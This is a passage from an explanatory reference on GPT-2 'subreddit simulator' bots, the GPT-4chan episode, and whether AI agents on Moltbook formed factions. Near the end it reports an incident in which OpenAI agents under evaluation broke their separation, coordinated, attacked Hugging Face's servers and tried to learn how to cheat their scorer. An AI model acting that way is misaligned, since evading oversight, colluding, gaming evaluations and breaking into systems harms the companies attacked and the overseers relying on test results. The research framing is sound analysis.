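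The other results count against taking this as evidence that each model has a separate compartment for dislike of outsiders. The connections behind kindness to "us" only partly overlapped with those behind hostility to "them", and fine-tuning changed which connections mattered. Disrupting the important ones reduced the bias, but it also made the models worse at judging grammar and predicting ordinary text. The hostility seems to share connections with the general ability to write English. Prama and colleagues say that their term "us-vs.-them bias" describes differences in output and does not imply that models have social identities.

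### Whether the bots had enemies

An enemy is somebody you keep opposing because of who they are. The best argument that the bots had enemies is that their leanings lasted. Diwan and colleagues found that each bot kept to its own community's vocabulary over months of comments, and the partisan experiments make it likely that some bots also kept their communities' dislikes.

If the r/atheism bot reliably answered religious claims with scorn, someone who counted its replies over several years might correctly find that it was most hostile to the bot for some religious subreddit. A spectator who only wanted to predict what would happen next could reasonably use "enemies" as shorthand.

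The bots' scorn would have depended on the claim rather than the account that made it, because the context did not show who had written each comment. The bots also replied mostly to themselves, so unlike most people in a quarrel, a bot that insulted at a constant rate would have directed most of its insults at itself.

The bots also had nothing to lose. A person who calls a stranger's post the dumbest thing they have ever read may want to win the argument, impress other readers or protect something they care about. The bot that wrote those words had no money in used cars, no reputation to keep up and no memory of the exchange afterwards. The argument ended when the program stopped prompting the bots for replies.

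The bots often abused people who had no connection with them. Vice found that the Markov bots of 2015 shamed fat people and attacked Ellen Pao, Reddit's chief executive.

That leaves the impression of particular feuds, which the favourite threads encouraged. Because the program paired bots at random, chance alone would have produced plenty of candidates. On the assumptions used earlier for mixed threads, one of any two bots replied to the other about six times in seven months. If a tenth of all replies were hostile, whoever was answering whom, the chance that at least two of those six were hostile is

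1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.11.

Of the 8,385 possible pairs, more than 900 would have at least two hostile replies between them. A reader who saw two such replies from the same pair would have had what looked like good evidence of a grudge.

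## Forums where bots and people mixed

On r/SubSimulatorGPT2, people could read and vote but not write. Another forum, r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, let them post and reply to the bots. Each bot there had its own owner and ran on that owner's machine, with no central program pairing bots at random. The bots answered comments from both people and other bots as they appeared.

### One owner, one bot

The forum's hobbyists shared a free program called ssi-bot, which covered the whole process of building and running a bot. The owner chose one or more subreddits to give the bot a personality, downloaded their posts and comments from Pushshift, and exported them to a text file with markers for posts and replies, much as disumbrationist had done. After fine-tuning GPT-2 on the file, the owner opened a Reddit account for the bot and left the program running day and night, as the forum required.

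These bots were smaller than disumbrationist's. The instructions recommended 6 to 10 megabytes of text for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. disumbrationist had used 80 to 120 megabytes and a model nearly three times as large. Google offered a suitable graphics processor free for 8 to 12 hours at a time. The finished bot needed only an ordinary processor and about 4 gigabytes of memory, so an old laptop could run it.

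Low costs let many people own a bot, but bots trained on small files were more likely to copy them. The instructions warned that a model might overfit if trained on less than 6 megabytes of data. They also suggested leaving out regular notices such as "Weekly Thread", because a bot trained on them would repeat them too often.

Owners could also mix communities. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon (2023), in *The Imperial Haiku Commission Approves This Message*, a short conference paper about the forum, give these examples:

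| Bot | Some or all of its training subreddits |
|---|---|
| u/Chess-GPT2 | r/chess, r/chessporn, r/highIQsociety |
| u/OldGodsLover-bot | r/paganism, r/Hellenism |
| u/Conspiracy_GPT2 | r/conspiracies, r/conspiracytheories, r/aliens |
| u/Uncle-Joe-Bot | r/The_Donald, r/Incels, r/Conservative, r/Conspiracy |

The owner created u/Chess-GPT2 by combining three communities, apparently as a joke about conceited chess players, so nobody could compare the bot with a single human subreddit the way Diwan and colleagues did for r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

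Whelan-Shamy and Carlon thought the bots' personalities differed markedly. In their example, a bot asked about alternatives to socialism. u/Conspiracy_GPT2 answered that "there is a method to everything", and u/Chess-GPT2 wrote, "No, we don't need to make a society of people who don't work", a reply they described as elitist. But the second reply mentions neither chess nor intelligence, and it would have seemed just as in character from u/Uncle-Joe-Bot. Readers may have inferred much of the personality from the account name.

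The paper misnames the forum as "r/SubSimulatorGPT2Interactive" and shortens this to "Subreddit Simulator", which is the name of the 2015 forum. In notes on the talk, Bruns describes some 250 bots, with a new post every hour and a comment every three minutes, which is the 2015 forum's schedule. The bots in the paper clearly belong to r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, but some of the general remarks may apply to the older forum.

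### How a phrase could spread

On r/SubSimulatorGPT2, bots could pick up a phrase from one another only within a single short thread. On r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, the bots read whatever was on the forum at the time, so one bot's comment became part of another's context. People could also quote a phrase they liked in a new thread a week later.

GPT-2, especially its smallest version, tends to repeat words already in its context. *SubSimGPT2Interactive on Lemmy*, a page from a later offshoot of the forum, has a post by a bot posing as an Olympic fighter. The post mentions the Russian Anti-Doping Agency once, then about twenty more times, until it contains almost nothing else. The bot was copying its own earlier words, but it could copy another bot's words in the same way, since the model receives both as text to continue.

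A simple calculation shows how much the number of replies matters. Suppose that every comment containing a phrase gets 1.5 replies from bots on average, and that 40 per cent of those replies repeat the phrase. Each use then leads to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 further uses, and the expected total, including the first, is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

If people's interest keeps the thread going and raises the average to 2.25 replies, each use leads to an average of 0.9 more, and the total rises to 10. This 50% increase in replies would quadruple the number of uses, even though the bots would be no more likely to copy than before.

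The Lemmy page also has a few posts with formatting markers that the software should have hidden. In some of these posts, the marker that opens a reply includes a username. disumbrationist's training files apparently had no usernames, so at least one of the later bots had information about authors that the earlier ones lacked. This information matters for the question of factions, but the bot probably could not do much with it, because the names in a training file belonged mostly to people on other subreddits, and a bot would rarely encounter them again.

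### The Imperial Haiku Commission

A bot called u/Urist_Chensusaku wrote, "Dear comrades, Imperial Haiku Commission approves this message." Whelan-Shamy and Carlon report that other bots adopted, repeated and commented on the name, which exists only on this forum. The fictional commission was a small forerunner of the invented religions that appeared on Moltbook in 2026.

Whelan-Shamy and Carlon see the episode as culture that bots and people made together. They call the forum a "pioneer community", a group that experiments with a technology before most people use it, and include the bots among its members. In their view, the bots create "lore" as well as believable comments. The best support for this reading is that the joke about an Imperial Haiku Commission seems to have started on the forum, since no human subreddit had one. The running jokes on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, by contrast, came from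 the human subreddits in the training files.

Simpler causes could produce the same result, and each would leave a different trail:

| Cause | Where the phrase should appear |
|---|---|
| Copying from context | Below a comment that already contains it |
| A habit of the first bot | In new threads, but only in comments by u/Urist_Chensusaku |
| Training on the forum's own posts | In new threads, in comments by bots trained after the phrase first appeared |
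| Encouragement by people | In threads where a person has just used it |

Copying from context very probably played a part, because GPT-2 ordinarily does this. The wording also made copying easy, since "approves this message", a stock phrase from American election advertisements, can follow any comment. A bot could repeat it without keeping track of what the Commission was or what it had approved.

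But copying from context cannot carry a phrase from one thread to the next. The phrase could persist in a bot's parameters if its owner trained it on the forum's own posts. This is possible, since Whelan-Shamy and Carlon mention that the bots learned from both human and bot data. A slogan that occurred a few dozen times in a 6-megabyte file would be the sort of repeated text that GPT-2 tends to memorise.

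People could do the same much faster. Someone who found the Commission funny could mention it in a new post, and every bot that answered would have the name in its context. Someone had to decide to retrain a bot, and the retraining took hours, so people were probably the main link between threads.

Whelan-Shamy and Carlon published no dates or counts for the phrase, so their paper cannot establish which cause mattered most. They used ethnographic methods, reading threads closely and, according to Bruns, interviewing bot makers. These methods are good for learning what the forum meant to its people, but they do not distinguish a bot taking part in a joke from one copying the last line it received.

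The claim of a shared culture is reasonable if it means that people enjoyed and preserved something a bot had written by chance. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon go further, borrowing a description of bots as having "their own distinctive goals" and giving the bots, their designers and the moderators the same standing on the forum. But the ssi-bot program gave a bot no goal beyond producing the next comment, and their standing was unequal because moderators could remove bots.

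### Verification and bans

The moderators required owners to have their bots verified, and the accounts were labelled as bots. Readers could tell which accounts ran on a program, but they could not be sure that the program had written every comment, because an owner could log in and write one.

People imitate bots on Reddit. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, use "botting" to mean any repetitive posting, including by hand, and point out that repetition alone is not evidence of automation. Some of the comments about the Imperial Haiku Commission could have come from people playing along.

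The forum also had content rules, and its moderators removed hateful posts and sometimes whole bots. The bot makers whom Whelan-Shamy and Carlon interviewed acknowledged that the training data sometimes led to problematic comments, and they thought the forum needed rules for how bots interacted. u/Uncle-Joe-Bot, which was trained on r/The_Donald, r/Incels and two other subreddits, was banned in 2020, but Whelan-Shamy and Carlon do not say whether the moderators or Reddit banned it.

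The ssi-bot instructions warned owners that Reddit had banned bots running the software, along with their owners' main accounts and any others at the same internet address. Reddit could impose these bans even when only the moderators had seen the offending comment, and the forum's moderators could not reverse them.

The software therefore used a small language model from a package called Detoxify to rate the bots' comments for toxicity, and the owner could add a list of banned words. The instructions recommended training on inoffensive subreddits, but said that even those could cause trouble. For example, a comment about Nazis is normal in r/history, but a bot trained there might mention them under an unrelated post.

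These filters make it harder to judge the language models from the forum's threads. A friendly thread might mean that the models had learned from friendly communities, or that the software had removed the insults. The bots behaved well partly because their owners, who did not want to lose their Reddit accounts, filtered what they posted.

### Bots among people who had not agreed to them

On 1 April 2019, an account called GPT2 began to answer almost every comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Readers had no warning, unlike people who went to r/SubSimGPT2Interactive knowing that they would meet bots. The account was an April Fools' joke that used a model trained on the site's well-rated comments.

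The account's name, GPT2, was accurate, but some readers did not believe it. One was disappointed that the comments were "merely human-written", but another noticed that replies arrived within about five seconds, too fast for a person. Readers also complained that the account was drowning out everyone else. After it had posted 131 comments with an average score of −4.4, the moderators banned it for 364 days, until the next 1 April.

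Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, ran a much larger experiment in 2022 and did not label his bots. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, and called the result GPT-4chan. The board is notorious for racism, sexism and conspiracy theories. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) puts the training text at 134.5 million posts, which covered three and a half years.

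He then connected the model to /pol/. Its posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, so users could follow the bot from thread to thread even though the board is anonymous. Input reported that the bot made about 1,500 posts in the first 24 hours, or slightly more than one a minute.

The users soon started threads to work out who was behind the flag. Some suspected a bot, and others suspected a government agent. Some thought a bot would not answer the way this poster did, and one took its remarks about a "wife" as a sign that it was a real person. Another user decided from the number of posts that "this is many, a team, and they are here for a reason".

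The best clue that the Seychelles poster was a bot was a series of replies with no text. 4chan users often post pictures without words, and the model had learned to leave the text empty but could not attach a picture. The Next Web reports that after 48 hours many users had recognised the bot, and Kilcher turned it off. Most of them had missed nine other bots he had been running for the previous 24 hours. The bots had left more than 15,000 replies that day, over a tenth of all posts on /pol/. Kilcher made some changes and ran the bots for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

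The user who suspected a team was right that there was more than one account, but a single model was posting through all ten. It had no known instruction to make the accounts work together, and the posts were made for a YouTube video. Users had inferred an organised group with a purpose from the volume and manner of the posts, just as spectators of the Reddit forums did from a few good quarrels.

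The bots may also have talked to each other. In *This is the worst AI ever*, the Reddit thread where Kilcher announced the project, one reader asked whether the other nine bots had joined the speculation about the Seychelles bot. If the bots chose posts to answer at random, about a tenth of their replies, or some 3,000, went to other bots. Neither the bots nor the people on the board could reliably tell which posts came from bots.

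Users on /pol/ kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had removed his, and "Seychelles" became slang on the board. The hidden bots gave users a reason to distrust one another, while people on r/SubSimGPT2Interactive joked together about the labelled bots there. The comparison is rough because distrust was already normal on /pol/.

### The argument over GPT-4chan

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without informing them, obtaining their consent or having any oversight. She added that many of the board's users were under age and that some belonged to the groups the bots insulted. She argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment.

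Kilcher replied that he was not an academic. In a Motherboard article copied by the AI Incident Database, he called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and described his bots as among the mildest posters on 4chan. He had limited how much the bots posted and had not released the code that ran them. He asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. In a statement to The Verge, quoted by The Gradient, he said users had only wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting everywhere.

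Kilcher's request for an example does not answer the objection about consent, which applies whether or not anyone was harmed. His statement to The Verge also plays down the mutual accusations among users. But /pol/ was already full of similar abuse, and nobody in the dispute produced a documented case of injury. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, said only that it was "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge.

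Kilcher had also put the trained model online for anyone to download. The Gradient found this hard to defend, because the release spared a would-be abuser much of the work of building a hate-speech bot, and researchers could have requested access individually. The model's documentation contained a strong warning against using it in the real world without strict limits. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access.

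On 21 June 2022, the AI researcher Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, counted 360 signatories by 5 July, most of them from established universities and companies. She notes that Kilcher had worked outside any such institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. No ethics board had authority over the hobbyists on Reddit either, and their safeguards came from the forum's rules, the filters in their software and Reddit's power to ban them.

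### How the GPT-2 forums declined

The Reddit forums were already past their peak by then. Sun and colleagues found a surge of posts by conversational bots in late 2020 and early 2021, much of it from GPT-2 models on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 and r/SubSimGPT2Interactive. They identified four GPT-2 communities in 2021. Those two and r/CoopandPabloPlayHouse were simulated discussions, while r/CoopandPabloArtHouse showcased generative models.

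A "community" in this study is a group of bots that posted in the same places. To measure the link between two bots, the researchers took each subreddit where both had posted in a given year, counted the posts of the less active bot, and added up the results:

link between bots i and j = sum over subreddits s of min(posts by i in s, posts by j in s).

If one bot posted 300 times in r/SubSimGPT2Interactive and another posted 50 times, that subreddit would add 50 to the strength of their link. The total across subreddits is the largest number of times the two could have interacted. Sun and colleagues did not examine who replied to whom, so a tight cluster shows only that the bots posted in the same forum.

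By 2024, these communities had largely dissolved, and only r/SubSimGPT2Interactive had grown. Having people on the forum may have helped, because someone whose bot gets replies has a reason to keep it running. Spreading the work over many owners probably helped too, since the forum could lose any one of them and continue, whereas r/SubSimulatorGPT2 depended on disumbrationist's program. Because only one forum survived, it is impossible to separate these explanations.

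The researchers' selection rule could also favour the mixed forum. They included only accounts with at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" replies. People could reply on r/SubSimGPT2Interactive but not on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, so bots on the interactive forum were more likely to be included.

Sun and colleagues found that the number of active bots had been falling since the beginning of 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced charges for its API, the interface through which outside programs read the site and post to it. The charges, announced in April 2023 for access that had been free, may have hastened the decline but did not start it. In June thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest, as described in Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). Bot posts rose sharply just before the new terms took effect on 1 July, fell almost to zero, and then partly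 recovered.

The study covers only bots that users recognised and rated. Newer language models write more convincingly, and some accounts that use them may have escaped notice. The figures therefore show a decline in openly labelled hobby bots, but automated posting overall may have increased.

Some of the forum's members set up a community on Lemmy, a network of independently run sites that work much like Reddit. They called it the new home of r/SubSimGPT2Interactive on that network and asked bot owners to filter toxic text. Two years after its founding it had 125 readers, and the front-page posts that showed a date were about as old as the community. Several of the posts open with "My short bio:", a standard line from r/IAmA, where people invite questions about their lives, so at least one bot was probably trained on posts from there. One post consists only of "Hi everyone,". The move evidently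 attracted few people, and the original forum on Reddit carried on.

Reddit's next restrictions are more serious for the bots that remain. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, sets out the timetable that Reddit announced on 30 September 2026:

- 31 October 2026: Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access.
- 12 January 2027: it begins to cut off apps whose developers have not registered or responded.
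- March 2027: public access ends for everyone else.

Reddit also scheduled its RSS feeds, which let other software follow new posts, to end on 13 November 2026. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reddit blamed automated copying of its pages. Bots can continue after March only if their owners move them to Reddit's Developer Platform or have a written agreement with the company. By the end of September, owners had registered more than 14,000 apps and bots to move.

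Bots that run on ssi-bot connect to Reddit through the public API, usually from a rented server or a home computer. The software's developers no longer maintain it, so its remaining users would have to adapt it themselves.

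## What the early forums imply for factions among later AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks for an owner. The site copies Reddit, with topical forums called submolts, and people are meant to read but not post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own agent. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a model such as Anthropic's Claude into a personal assistant. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, 4 million posts and 19 million comments. On 10 March, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

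Within days the site seemed to have factions. An agent called Memeothy founded the Church of Molt, whose followers, the Crustafarians, revere a divine claw. The first 64 agents to join became prophets, who could add verses to its scripture. Another agent opened a submolt called the Claw Republic, which it described as the "first government & society of molts", and wrote a manifesto for it. The church is better documented than the Claw Republic.

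### The argument from precedent

Scott Alexander sent his own agent to Moltbook and found that its comments resembled those of the other agents. His Astral Codex Ten post *Best Of Moltbook* points out that Reddit is a major source of training data, so models should be unusually good at imitating its users, and says r/SubredditSimulator "proved this a long time ago". He considers it new that the agents are "playing themselves", each writing as an AI agent with the experiences it has actually had. For example, an agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times offered an Islamic perspective on other agents' posts.

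r/SubredditSimulator is a weak precedent, because its Markov bots could not follow a conversation. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 supports the point better, although GPT-2 needed fine-tuning on each subreddit before it sounded like one.

A related view is that a site like Moltbook works as a writing prompt. Its Reddit-like layout leads agents to write the sort of text people write on Reddit, much as a post about used cars led bots to write comments about used cars. Alexander later looked at sites that agents and their owners had modelled on other platforms. The agents on a copy of 4chan used the board's quotation style but were not especially offensive, so the setting seems to have affected form more than content.

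Moltbook also prompted its agents directly. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, notes that the site's instruction file suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". That file also contained the phrase "my human", which many readers took as a sign of how agents saw their owners.

Applied to factions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Models trained on Reddit tend to write like Reddit users in a setting that resembles Reddit.
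2. Reddit users often praise their own group, mock outsiders and found joke institutions.
3. The early bots produced talk of this kind without having any group interests.
4. Moltbook resembles Reddit, and its agents run on models trained on Reddit text.
5. Factional talk on Moltbook can therefore arise without group interests.

Alexander does not set the argument out in this form, and his own conclusion is more open. The argument is sound, but it does not show that factional talk among agents is always imitation. A threatening sentence does not prove that anyone is in danger, because actors say such things on stage, but people also make real threats, often in the same words.

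The early forums do reduce the value of talk as evidence. The odds of a real faction, after someone has seen factional talk, are

odds beforehand × P(talk | faction) ÷ P(talk | no faction).

Suppose a reader initially thinks a faction is 5 per cent likely, and that a real one would produce factional talk 95 per cent of the time. If agents without a faction produced such talk only 5 per cent of the time, seeing it would raise the probability of a faction to 50 per cent. If they produced it 60 per cent of the time, seeing it would raise the probability only to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, but the imitated quarrels on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 are a good reason to choose a high rate for agents without a faction. The quarrels have no bearing on other kinds of evidence, such as what agents give up for one another.

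### How the later agents differ

The precedent is only as good as the resemblance between the bots and the agents:

| | Bot on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 | Agent on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Source of identity | One subreddit's text, and from 2020 a label | The owner's instructions and the agent's own work |
| Memory | None between threads | Text files that the agent writes and rereads |
| Choice of whom to answer | A random draw | The agent picks from the posts it sees |
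| Tools | None | Software, websites, messages and sometimes payments |
| Human steering | One person designed the whole forum | Each owner can direct an agent at any time |

The early forums are a weaker precedent mainly because later agents have memory. An agent can record that it has joined the church and read the note the next day. A prolific agent called Eudaemon_0 took up an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off, apparently from the prayer-time agent, and kept returning to it. Alexander suspected that a messaging app was keeping the idea in the agent's context. But memory was unreliable. In one of the most popular early posts, an agent admitted registering a second account after forgetting the first.

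Tools matter nearly as much. When an early bot wrote that it was banning somebody, no one was banned. The later agent that founded the church also built it a website, and a group that can build things has ways to recruit and keep members.

Agents could choose whom to answer, but this made less difference than it might have because the site's feed determined much of the pairing, as a random draw had on r/SubSimulatorGPT2. Li found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents came from a comment on a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8 per cent from a mention by name.

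An owner can turn an agent into a devout Crustafarian with one sentence, whereas a community bot had to be trained on hundreds of thousands of comments. But the owner can undo the change just as quickly, and the agents did not keep closely to their descriptions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote with the self-descriptions on their profiles. Only 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments passed a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of randomly matched pairs would pass. Automated token trades made up more than half of all posts in the dataset and probably lowered the figure for posts. Even so, the older bots may have had steadier voices, since theirs came from training.

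Human steering also makes factional talk less informative, because a person may have ordered a Crustafarian post. The early forums do not illustrate this problem. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent. When Alexander searched Twitter for owners' prompts, he found only a handful, mostly like "go viral" or "post something provocative".

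### Who founded the church

The human behind Memeothy, known online as rk, says that the agent started the religion "while I slept". Li tested such claims by looking at the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and the agent then reads the site and decides whether to write. A person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated a score for each account:

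coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, while one with nine gaps of six minutes and one gap of 19.1 hours scores 2.85. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. The account that announced the church scored above 2.

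This is weak evidence against rk's account. An agent with a single broad instruction could also post in bursts, and the score describes the account's whole history, not the night in question. Li traced six famous Moltbook topics to their first posts and could score four of the accounts. None scored below 0.5, which Li takes as support for human involvement. But only 26.5 per cent of all the accounts Li could score were below 0.5, so four accounts chosen at random would all score 0.5 or higher about 29 per cent of the time (0.735⁴).

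Li also reads the playful detail in the announcement ("63 Prophet seats remain") as a sign of human writing. But a small GPT-2 bot had apparently come up with the Imperial Haiku Commission years earlier, so a model can easily invent an absurd institution. Alexander also doubts that the religion kept going by itself. He suspects human guidance or a standing prompt to continue it, but says he has no conclusive evidence.

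### Signs of groups on Moltbook

The agents came closest to defending their communities during a flood of spam. A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 filled Moltbook with machine-readable posts, 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in 160 submolts devoted to other subjects, and 305 of those posts were complaints. They interpret the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms.

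Agents complained about spam in 30 of the 60 submolts that discussed the scheme without having received any of its posts, so many were probably objecting to the state of the whole site. An agent that objects to spam in its own submolt might instead be protecting a group it belongs to. Complaining about spam is one of the most common things people do on Reddit. Alexander saw agents propose action against other spammers but make no progress.

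One person was probably behind the best coordination on the site. Li found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments in the data, almost entirely on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one operator controlled all four. As with Yannic Kilcher's ten bots on 4chan, a reader could have mistaken the accounts for an organised group.

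Members of a lasting group would normally answer each other, and agents on Moltbook seldom did. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook*, mapped who replied to whom and found that 13.6 per cent of links ran in both directions on Moltbook, compared with 31 per cent on Reddit. Feng and colleagues give 2.9 per cent for Moltbook, and Li gives 1.1 per cent. The studies used different dates and samples, and Li counted only comments on posts, while Zhu and colleagues also counted replies to comments. The comparison with Reddit is the most useful because Zhu and colleagues used the same method for both sites.

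*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that influence on Moltbook was short-lived, that no shared points of reference became stable, and that agents did not grow more alike by interacting. A church with a fixed scripture might be an exception, but the results are for the whole site and do not cover the church separately.

The studies also qualify Alexander's remark that models can reproduce Reddit "near-perfectly". The agents wrote posts that might start a movement far more readily than they carried on the conversations needed to sustain one.

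### Role-play with real effects

Alexander returned to the subject a few days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* and replied to people who dismissed everything on the site as role-play. He set aside whether the agents are conscious and asked whether their posts have real causes and real effects. For example, he asked whether an agent that complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project is really working on one, and whether followers of a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath stop using them in their ordinary work.

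Alexander's main example is a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair and asks himself at each moment what a real barbarian would do. He recruits a horde, robs the bank, defeats the police and takes over the town. Alexander suggests that by then it makes no difference whether the man is still playing a part.

The early bots met neither condition, since they had nothing at stake and no tools. An agent on Moltbook could meet the first, since it might have a real project and a real owner to complain about. Effects were harder to find, and Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He had seen agents start religions and political movements, but most of these attracted nobody else or got only one or two promises of help.

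Alexander put this down partly to the limits of the models. Claude Opus 4.5, which many of the agents used, could complete about half of a set of programming tasks that take a person four hours. A person can write a manifesto in four hours but can't build a following. The church and a rival faith called Emergence had lasted three days and gained tens or hundreds of adherents, though he suspected this was due to outside help. He expected the limits to be temporary, since the length of task that models could manage was doubling about every five months.

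The reply works against anyone who thinks the word "role-play" settles the matter, but it doesn't settle whether a group is a faction. If the barbarian's horde were four puppets he controlled, he would still have committed a real robbery, but without a real horde. Crustafarianism also lacked an enemy. Memeothy suggested to the followers of Emergence that their two religions might be versions of the same truth.

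### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The strongest case against treating group behaviour as mere imitation came five months later. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a security evaluation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored their work so they could cheat it.

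Nothing in the early forums suggested joint action on this scale. Some agents assigned work and others took it on, and METR judged that together they reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Their messages may well have borrowed from the way people write about teamwork, but that makes no difference to the company whose servers they broke into.

The case for calling the agents a faction is fairly good. They acted together against outsiders for several days, and their projects continued after individual agents had stopped running. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for what they called the "collective". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), and adds that agents often helped others when doing so didn't help with their own task.

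But OpenAI had also unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be solved, so a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments often looked for those with little left to lose. There are also few outsiders to compare them with, since METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can act together, but it is hard to know whether they favoured each other as members of a faction or would have helped any agent with the same problem.

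### Four tests for a faction

The four tests below are this reference's own analysis. Two experiments from autumn 2026, neither of which used Moltbook, help show what each test would measure.

If agents favour fellow members only while they have a record of earlier dealings in context, the favouritism should fade when that record is removed. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the record of those rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

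When agents could keep points for themselves, the group label alone produced about 2 points of favouritism. The record added between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, so most of the favouritism would disappear if the context were cleared. When Chen also hid the labels and gave the other agents new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 models, so without labels the agents had been favouring individuals they recognised.

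On Moltbook, an agent could restore its allegiance to a group from its memory files, so a tester would need to clear the conversation first and then the files. If the group survived the first step but not the second, it would depend on those files, as many human institutions depend on written records.

An agent gives up nothing when it praises or upvotes another. In one version of Chen's experiment, agents had to give all ten points away, and the label alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism on GPT-4.1 mini. When agents could keep points, most of this apparent loyalty disappeared and the figure fell to 1.8. The same happened on all 12 models that showed a large effect when they had to give everything away, with the median dropping from about 6 points to about 2.

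An agent can pass this test by copying what its group has done. Chen wrote false records in which each agent's own group had favoured the other side, and agents on all 15 models then favoured the other side too, even though they gave up points by doing so. These agents copied the behaviour in the records, whereas the early bots copied communities in their training text.

Copied favouritism could still hold a faction together, because people also learn whom to favour by watching others. When Chen let agents move to other groups for free, including richer ones, agents running on eight models turned down every offer. But on some of the weaker models, most agents left when the richest other group invited them.

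*Does it survive a change of model or instructions?* Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had 9 to 25 agents, from up to five families of models, play two cooperative games. In one, they had to agree on a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others. The researchers grouped the agents by how often they adopted each other's votes, then scored how well the groups matched the model families. A score near 0 means no match, and 1 is a perfect match. The ranges below cover both games:

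| What the agents saw | Match between groups and families |
|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.69, measured against the names shown |

The agents kept much of their grouping when the model behind a name changed, but stopped grouping when the names were removed. Colours also worked as labels. These groups came from the instructions and would not have survived new ones.

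The result also makes r/SubSimulatorGPT2 a weaker precedent, because a label there could change only what a bot wrote, while in the games it changed whose decisions the agents followed. Nothing in the games rewarded the agents for splitting up, and doing so hurt all of them. Groups with visible names succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for groups without them. The games lasted 30 rounds at most, so they cannot show whether such camps would persist.

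*Does it exceed what scripted community bots produce?* A tester could build a copy of the forum in which each bot has a group label but no memory and no choice of whom to answer. Any favouritism there would come from imitation and the labels. The figure to look for is

(support for own group − support for others) among the agents, minus the same difference among the scripted bots.

If agents supported 60 per cent of comments from their own group and 40 per cent of the rest, the gap would be 20 points. If scripted bots had a gap of 15 points, only 5 of the agents' 20 points would need another explanation.

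An apparent feud between two bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, such as those for r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, and the Church of Molt would do as follows:

| Test | The two bots | The Church of Molt |
|---|---|---|
| Outlasts a cleared context | The hostile wording could return, but no relationship would | Possible through memory files and the website; untested |
| Favours members at a cost | No: the bots had nothing to give up | Joining and writing verses cost very little |
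| Survives a new model or instructions | No: a new label would change sides at once | Doubtful if a standing prompt kept it going |
| Exceeds scripted bots | No: these are the scripted bots | The website does, but one owner could account for it |

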